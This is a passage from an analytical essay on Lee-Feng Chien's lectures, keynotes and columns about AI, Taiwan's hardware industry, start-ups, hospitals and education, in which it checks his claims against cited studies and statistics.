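Having many other companies also gives less protection than it appears to. Server makers can't ship AI servers without TSMC's processors, so an earthquake or blockade that stopped TSMC's factories would soon stop server production too. They also sell to the same few buyers, the companies that build data centres. If those buyers cut their spending, most of the 30 companies on Morgan Stanley's map would lose orders at the same time. In 2024 Chien warned about relying on a single industry as well as a single company, and the growth of system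 integrators doesn't reduce the reliance on one industry.

### The case against one-person companies

On 19 November 2026 Chien gave a keynote at Meet Taipei, a start-up fair, on what is left for founders when AI can do everything. The fullest report is Guo's *AI創業為何有人成功、有人失敗？* (2026) for BusinessNext, which co-organised the fair. Chien told founders to consider AI as a co-founder before looking for a human one. But he said automation only lets a company compete, since rivals have the same tools and can copy today's idea tomorrow. He attributed 80% of the advantage to knowledge of a field and 20% to skill with AI.

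Those percentages are a rule of thumb. Language models already contain much of what is in medical and legal textbooks, so a founder's protection must come from other knowledge, such as which problems customers will pay to have solved. Chien's example was National Taiwan University Hospital, which he understood was about to exhibit more than 100 AI projects with the university, many of them built by doctors.

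He then advised strongly against starting a one-person company in Taiwan. The show notes to BusinessNext's podcast episode a week later give the argument more fully: one-person companies suit only Silicon Valley, where founders can sell to the whole world and find every professional service they need nearby. Taiwan's global business is mostly in hardware, or software combined with hardware, because pure software companies lack that kind of support at home. Hardware needs a team, so Taiwanese founders should work in teams.

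In Silicon Valley, according to the notes, 19 of 100 start-ups chosen this year by Y Combinator, a well-known Californian programme for young companies, were one-person companies. The figure is unsourced and unconfirmed. Y Combinator took in several hundred companies in 2025, so the 100 are probably one group or a sample, and how they were selected could affect the result. A start-up with one founder may also have employees. Even if the figure is right, about four in five of these companies had more than one person.

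In his keynote, Chien described a wave of one-person companies in China. More than seven million opened in 2025, by official figures, and in one survey 75% of the founders had no technical background. He gave the example of a trader in Yiwu, a wholesale centre, who once could sell only within China because of language barriers. With AI agents, the trader can now serve customers in dozens of languages. Chien thought Taiwan could learn most from this, because services that were once hard to expand could now reach customers worldwide.

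If AI can do this for a trader in Yiwu, it can also do it in Taichung. Chien partly allowed for this by exempting founders who plan from the first day for markets such as the United States or Japan. With that exception, the size of Taiwan's market is a reason to sell abroad, but it is no longer much help in deciding how many people should start the company.

The premise about hardware is stronger. "Hardware is Taiwan's biggest moat," Chien said, meaning that its complete supply chain, from consumer electronics to semiconductors, is hard to copy. Demand for hardware is growing even in Silicon Valley. Liu (2026) reported in *AI會寫程式，卻還不會蓋晶圓廠！* that YouTube co-founder Steve Chen said at the same fair that hardware teams had risen from 2% to over 25% of Y Combinator's start-ups.

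A moat is supposed to keep rivals out, but foreign founders can use Taiwan's factories too. 創業小聚's *簡立峰：硬體是台灣最大護城河* (2026), a report from the fair, describes the Australian start-up Minimis, whose technology chief had flown to Taipei five times that year to find a manufacturer for its sports glasses. Taiwan would earn money from making the glasses, but the design and brand would stay Australian. Serval Robotics, a Taiwanese team in the same report, is closer to what Chien had in mind. It uses AI agents to design robots for particular jobs, and aims to cut the work from over a year to between a few weeks and three months.

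Some Taiwanese companies do sell pure software abroad. Appier, on whose board Chien sits, is listed in Tokyo and was Taiwan's first AI "unicorn", a start-up worth over US$1 billion. *軟體大未來* (2024), a book from Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs, presents the beauty-app maker Perfect and Gogolook as software companies with global markets. A ministry promoting the industry naturally picks its successes, so the book doesn't show how many other companies failed. All three companies have sizeable staffs, so their success doesn't contradict Chien's advice to work in teams.

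A 21-year-old student may be a better counterexample. According to 創業小聚's *一年開發45款App、年營收500萬美元* (2026), he produced 45 apps in a year and has annual revenue of US$5 million. Apps like these can reach customers through global app stores, so they don't need a large home market or factories. He would count against Chien's rule if he worked largely alone and from Taiwan.

The last premise, that hardware needs a team, holds for a company that develops, tests and manufactures its own device and supports its buyers. It applies less clearly to the companies Chien recommended most. He told founders that they did not need to make hardware and could use software and AI to make existing machines smarter. One person could write much of that software in 2026. Getting access to a manufacturer's machines and persuading the manufacturer to change its product is harder, and for this a founder may need experienced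 partners more than a large staff.

Chien also made suggestions beyond the hardware industry. He wanted start-ups to join with established companies, which have data, real problems to solve and customers abroad. Together they could use AI in research, for example to screen drugs or find new materials. He also saw openings in hotels, shops and health care, where employers can't find enough workers and would readily buy tools that do the missing work. He has an interest in both sides of such partnerships. Besides his seats at start-ups and at the food company Uni-President, he had become an independent director of the computer maker ASUS by January 2026, according to a speaker biography from National Pingtung University of Science and Technology. Even so, these suggestions address his 2024 worry better than the rise of the server makers does, because a hotel or a hospital would still need the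 software if orders for AI chips collapsed.

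## University lectures and an article on learning and work

Chien's university lectures are mostly about the people who would have to work with AI in places like those hotels and hospitals. He gave an early one on 21 October 2017, while he still ran Google Taiwan, at Tamkang University, where he had studied. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2017) reported it in *106 學年度教學與行政革新研討會*, a newspaper supplement on the university's seminar about AI in teaching and administration.

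Chien said there that people no longer needed to remember things as long as they could retrieve them, so they should learn to "ask" and to "copy". He knew that countries which value intellectual property tell people to think for themselves, but he thought the opposite was happening. This view fit his job as head of a search company's office. The university's shorter news report omits the advice to copy. In it, he told more than 180 staff that learning wasn't enough unless they could also find problems worth asking about. That version is closer to his later advice, in which he used "copying" as a criticism.

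He also thought the internet had already done Taiwan more harm than good, and he expected the world to end up as two countries, China and "non-China". That prediction was partly right. By December 2025 he was describing a "G2" of America and China that makes the leading models, while other countries mostly use them. But users haven't split into two camps, because Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Alibaba let anyone download their models, so companies elsewhere can run them alongside American ones.

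His view of Taiwan's hardware industry changed more. In 2017 he was pleased that TSMC, MediaTek and Hon Hai were among the world's hundred biggest spenders on research, and he called it ideal that no single business group held all this strength. Less than seven years later he warned about the country's reliance on TSMC.

### Working alongside machines

Chien returned to Tamkang on 9 April 2024 and told nearly 200 people that the year marked the beginning of human-machine collaboration. According to *Dr. Lee-Feng Chien*, the English report in the university newspaper 淡江時報, he said that AI might not replace people's jobs, but that "those who use AI will replace those who do not". The economist Richard Baldwin had said much the same at a World Economic Forum meeting in 2023. Chien wanted adults to tell children that the sky was their canvas and drones their watercolours. He thought art, medicine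 and teaching would survive and only the tools would change.

An audience member asked how to stop AI getting out of control. Chien answered that flying was still risky after little more than a century, but that international standards and strict rules had made dangerous machines controllable. This is a reasonable argument for regulation, but aviation regulators learned much of what they know from crashes, and aeroplanes don't make their own plans. Chien also told the questioner not to worry about AI replacing humans, because its designers had always meant it to surpass humans. As reported, this is closer to a reason to worry, though the newspaper may have mistranslated his answer.

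On 3 December 2025 he spoke at National Yang Ming Chiao Tung University, whose newsletter had announced the lecture in October. According to the listener's notes in *AI時代 未來人才*, he called everyone alive, including students, an "immigrant" to the AI age. The "natives", he said, were newborns or children not yet born, who would talk to machines and not need a keyboard or mouse. The American writer Marc Prensky had made the same distinction between digital natives and immigrants in 2001, but later research found that young people's computer skills varied far too much for age to predict them. By counting students as immigrants, Chien at least avoided assuming that they already knew how to use AI well.

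In his January 2026 slides, *企業AI賦能與未來人才*, Chien told people to become AI's conductor instead of a lost generation. He described a conductor as someone who helps AI and people understand each other and manages both human and AI colleagues. The slides were for his 40-minute talk on 22 January at the national conference of university presidents, scheduled after the education minister and the head of the science council that morning, according to National Pingtung University of Science and Technology's *115 年全國大專校院校長會議議程* (2026).

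Some of the numbers he showed the presidents need correcting. The line about AI stealing 21% of freelance jobs comes from a 2024 *Harvard Business Review* article, which reported that posts for work AI could easily automate fell 21% relative to posts for more manual work. That relative fall doesn't apply to freelancing as a whole. Another slide gives 2.5% as the share of white-collar work affected, but Goldman Sachs's 2.5% was the estimated share of all American employment that would be at risk if companies everywhere adopted the existing uses of AI. A third slide, on what the top 1% of people achieve with AI, gives the example of architects cutting a design from two weeks to six hours. Its only source is "Answer by Gemini", Google's chatbot. Chien labelled it honestly, but relying on a chatbot's answer fits poorly with the deck's warning against letting AI do one's thinking.

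### Taiwan's luck

Chien opened a lecture at China Medical University in Taichung on 25 June 2026 by saying that nobody on earth was luckier than the Taiwanese. The Central News Agency carried the host's press release about the lecture.

The luck was geopolitics and the world's demand for AI hardware. According to the release, Taiwan's stock market had grown from NT$20-odd trillion after the pandemic to NT$134 trillion, which gave the country three to four times its former resources. Those figures are inconsistent, since 134 is about five or six times 20-odd. The market was last worth so little in the crash of March 2020, when the pandemic was just starting. It had roughly tripled since the end of 2022, when it was worth about NT$44 trillion. Much of the gain also belongs to foreign shareholders.

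Chien called the hardware boom only an entrance ticket. He expected the fastest growth to come from bringing AI into industry (產業AI化), the use of AI for research and daily work in existing fields, rather than from companies that build large models. The phrase was one of five headings in the cabinet's 2018 AI action plan, so he was backing an established policy. The policy suits Taiwan, which can't outspend American model developers. Health care is a good place to start because almost everyone in Taiwan belongs to one public insurance scheme with decades of records. The drawback is that the underlying models would mostly be foreign, which is the national brain outsourcing he had warned about in 2023.

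### A hospital outside the system

He described three stages for AI in hospitals. First it takes over paperwork, such as medical records. Then it becomes a professional agent, such as the virtual case manager. In the last stage it is combined with medical robots, which carry out some physical care. He also expected simulation to cut drug development from ten years to five or less. That is optimistic, because clinical trials take up much of that time and simulation can't yet replace them.

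Chien thought it almost impossible to run experiments on this scale inside a working hospital, where the parts depend on one another and lives are at stake. His advice was to "start another one outside the system". He said that within five years, a leading hospital should gather its most enthusiastic and experienced clinicians and build a fully virtual hospital that runs entirely on data, with only about 1% of physical patients taking part. Medical experts would lead it, because the hard part is turning clinical knowledge into instructions for AI.

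Parts of this already exist. In 2015 the American hospital group Mercy opened a "hospital without beds", where staff monitor patients elsewhere by video and sensor. *Agent Hospital* (2024), from researchers at Tsinghua University in Beijing, describes a simulation in which language models play both the doctors and the patients. After treating about ten thousand simulated patients, the AI doctors scored 93% on a set of examination questions about respiratory disease. But a language model also generated the patients, so their illnesses could only be as varied as the model's knowledge of illness. Chien's 1% would have to supply everything the data lack, including symptoms that nobody thought to record. A virtual hospital would be useful for finding out which ideas fail, but it would be a poor way to prove that an idea is safe.

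He reminded the medical staff that AI will sometimes be wrong, so doctors must keep judging its answers critically. He was too relaxed about privacy. The technical solutions listed in the release include converting data into vectors, long rows of numbers that represent a text's meaning. John Morris and colleagues showed in *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (2023) that an attacker can often turn such numbers back into the original words, and they recovered patients' full names from the vectors of clinical notes. Chien's other suggestion, keeping the computers at the hospital, is safer.

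### Ask, use, manage, make

The second half of the lecture was about education. Chien said that pupils would soon have the kind of private tutor that only crown princes once had, and should learn directly by asking questions until they understood. He named four skills for this: ask, use, manage, make (問、用、管、造). Asking means posing a precise question, in professional terms where possible. Using means knowing which tool suits which situation. Managing means checking the quality of AI's work and automating at least 30% of one's daily tasks. Making means building agents for oneself or one's company.

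The January slides already had the motto "Good answers come from smart asks", with the example of a beginner who tells the AI to act as a sports coach and says the marathon is in six months. The slides don't include the four skills, so the press release is the only source for that list.

To use an example that isn't Chien's, suppose a hospital pharmacist writes instructions for patients who are starting warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots. If she asks only what such patients should avoid, she gets a general list, so she includes the patient's age, kidney function and other medicines, and asks for one page in plain Chinese. Next she chooses a tool that searches the hospital's approved drug leaflets, because a general chatbot may invent an interaction. She manages the work by checking drafts against the leaflets, noting the mistakes and deciding which patients still need instructions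 written by hand. Finally she makes an agent that drafts a page whenever a doctor prescribes warfarin and holds it until a pharmacist approves. Someone without her training could do the first two steps passably, but wouldn't notice a dangerous error in the draft.

Chien also said that one question and one answer is copying, ten of each is learning, and a hundred is creation. The listener's notes from December 2025 contain the same rule in nearly the same words, so it is his. The rule is easy to remember and discourages people from handing in the first answer, but the number of questions matters less than their purpose.

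Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin tested something close to this in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026). They had 52 programmers, mostly junior, learn an unfamiliar software library, and gave a random half of them an AI assistant. On a quiz afterwards, taken without AI, the assisted group averaged 50% and the others 67%. Assisted programmers who asked for explanations did well, while those who kept asking the assistant to find and fix their errors did badly, even though they asked plenty of questions. These subgroups had only a few people each, and the programmers chose how to use the assistant, so the comparison is only suggestive, but it fits Chien's intention better than his arithmetic.

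His advice on what to study is less consistent. In June he recommended having at least two specialities, which he called π-shaped talent, and criticised high schools for dividing pupils into science and humanities streams so early. In December, according to the listener, he had put breadth above depth because AI could supply the depth. Yet in a National Taiwan University lecture on 5 March 2025, he said that medical questions get more accurate answers when asked in professional rather than everyday language, according to Video Highlight's machine-generated summary of *AI時代:機會與挑戰*. Learning that language takes some depth, so the June advice is better.

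### Pupils who outsource their brains

The January slides present brain outsourcing as a progression in which people first outsourced calculation, memory and reading, and might later outsource learning, decisions and thought. In June Chien told schools not to ban AI from homework but to examine pupils orally the next day on the reasoning in their work. In the 2025 lecture he had cited Harvard as a model, saying students there could use AI at home but had to show their understanding orally in class. The method is sound but slow. Questioning a class of thirty for five minutes each takes two and a half hours, so most teachers could question only a few pupils a day.

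Pupils can learn less when AI does the work. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues ran a randomised experiment with nearly a thousand high-school pupils in Turkey, published as *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (2025). In four mathematics sessions, some classes practised with an ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4, some with a version that gave hints instead of answers, and some with only their books and notes. The ordinary chatbot raised practice scores by 48% and the hint version by 127%. All the pupils then sat an exam without AI. Those who had used the ordinary chatbot scored 17% lower than those who had used books, and didn't realise that they had learned less. The hint group did about as well as the book group.

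This supports Chien's remedy as well as his worry, since an oral examination would have exposed the problem the next day. It shows that pupils failed to gain an ability, not that they lost one they already had. The evidence for loss comes from doctors. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish clinics that had introduced AI to help find growths during colonoscopies. When the doctors there worked without it, the share of examinations in which they found a growth fell from 28% before AI was introduced to 22% afterwards. The study was observational, so something else may have contributed to the fall. Still, it should have interested Chien's audience of medical staff more than the homework did.

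Chien wanted change in schools to start outside the system too, because a new curriculum takes about ten years. He called on adventurous parents to join educational experiments, whose results could later push the official system to reform. Taiwan has had laws allowing experimental schooling since 2014. But children of adventurous parents are likely to do well under many methods, so their success wouldn't show that a method works for other children.

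### From answers to actions

In his BusinessNext column of 17 October 2026, *AI人才缺口在哪？*, Chien argued that learning should go beyond asking good questions. Anyone can get an answer by pressing a button, he wrote, so learning should move from "Answers to Actions", from knowing things to getting them done. He thought Taiwanese companies were decent users of AI but not yet designers. He compared being a good user to being good at installing an air conditioner you had bought, a skill you couldn't sell or compete with.

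People do make a living from installing air conditioners, and Chien's own January slides put installation and repair among the jobs that AI affects least. His point holds if it is about companies, since a company that only buys the same tools as its rivals gains no lead over them. Of his four skills, asking and using make someone a good user, while design begins with making. He expected quick learners to keep their advantage for another three to five years, after which creativity would matter more. He estimated that about 20 people in 100 learn well but only one or two in several thousand are creative, and he gave no source for either number.

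In the column, Chien asked how anyone will become senior if companies stop hiring beginners. There is some evidence for his premise. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), by Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen, found in American payroll records a 13% relative fall in employment among 22-to-25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI. Chien's answer, the column's most practical idea, was to turn school into a simulated workplace, where pupils think up problems themselves and solve one project after another with AI, perhaps from the first year of primary school.

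Simulators work well for pilots because engineers know exactly how an aircraft behaves, but an office is harder to simulate. Beginners in an office learn which customer always pays late, or when a manager's "fine" means no. Chien's slides list this unwritten company knowledge among AI's weak points. School projects could teach planning and checking, but they would work better with a real shop or clinic as the client, and graduates would still need employers willing to hire them.

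### The physical world

Chien told the Taichung audience that sport and group activities would matter more in the AI age, because children learn empathy, negotiation and leadership from winning and losing together. The press release adds that because AI has no physical senses, it absolutely cannot achieve human interaction and physical understanding in the foreseeable future. "Absolutely" may be the publicity writer's word. The claim is also hard to reconcile with the third stage described in the same lecture, in which AI and robots share the physical care of patients.

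Machines had already closed part of that gap. Chien's own January slides include Waymo's driverless taxis, whose paid rides had risen from 150,000 to 250,000 a week, and a humanoid robot that carries boxes in Amazon's warehouses. Such machines do sense their surroundings, through cameras and other sensors.

Neither job is close to nursing, because a robot can occasionally drop a box in a warehouse but must never drop a frail patient. Chien's advice about sport doesn't depend on the claim, since children would need to learn to lose gracefully even if robots could play.
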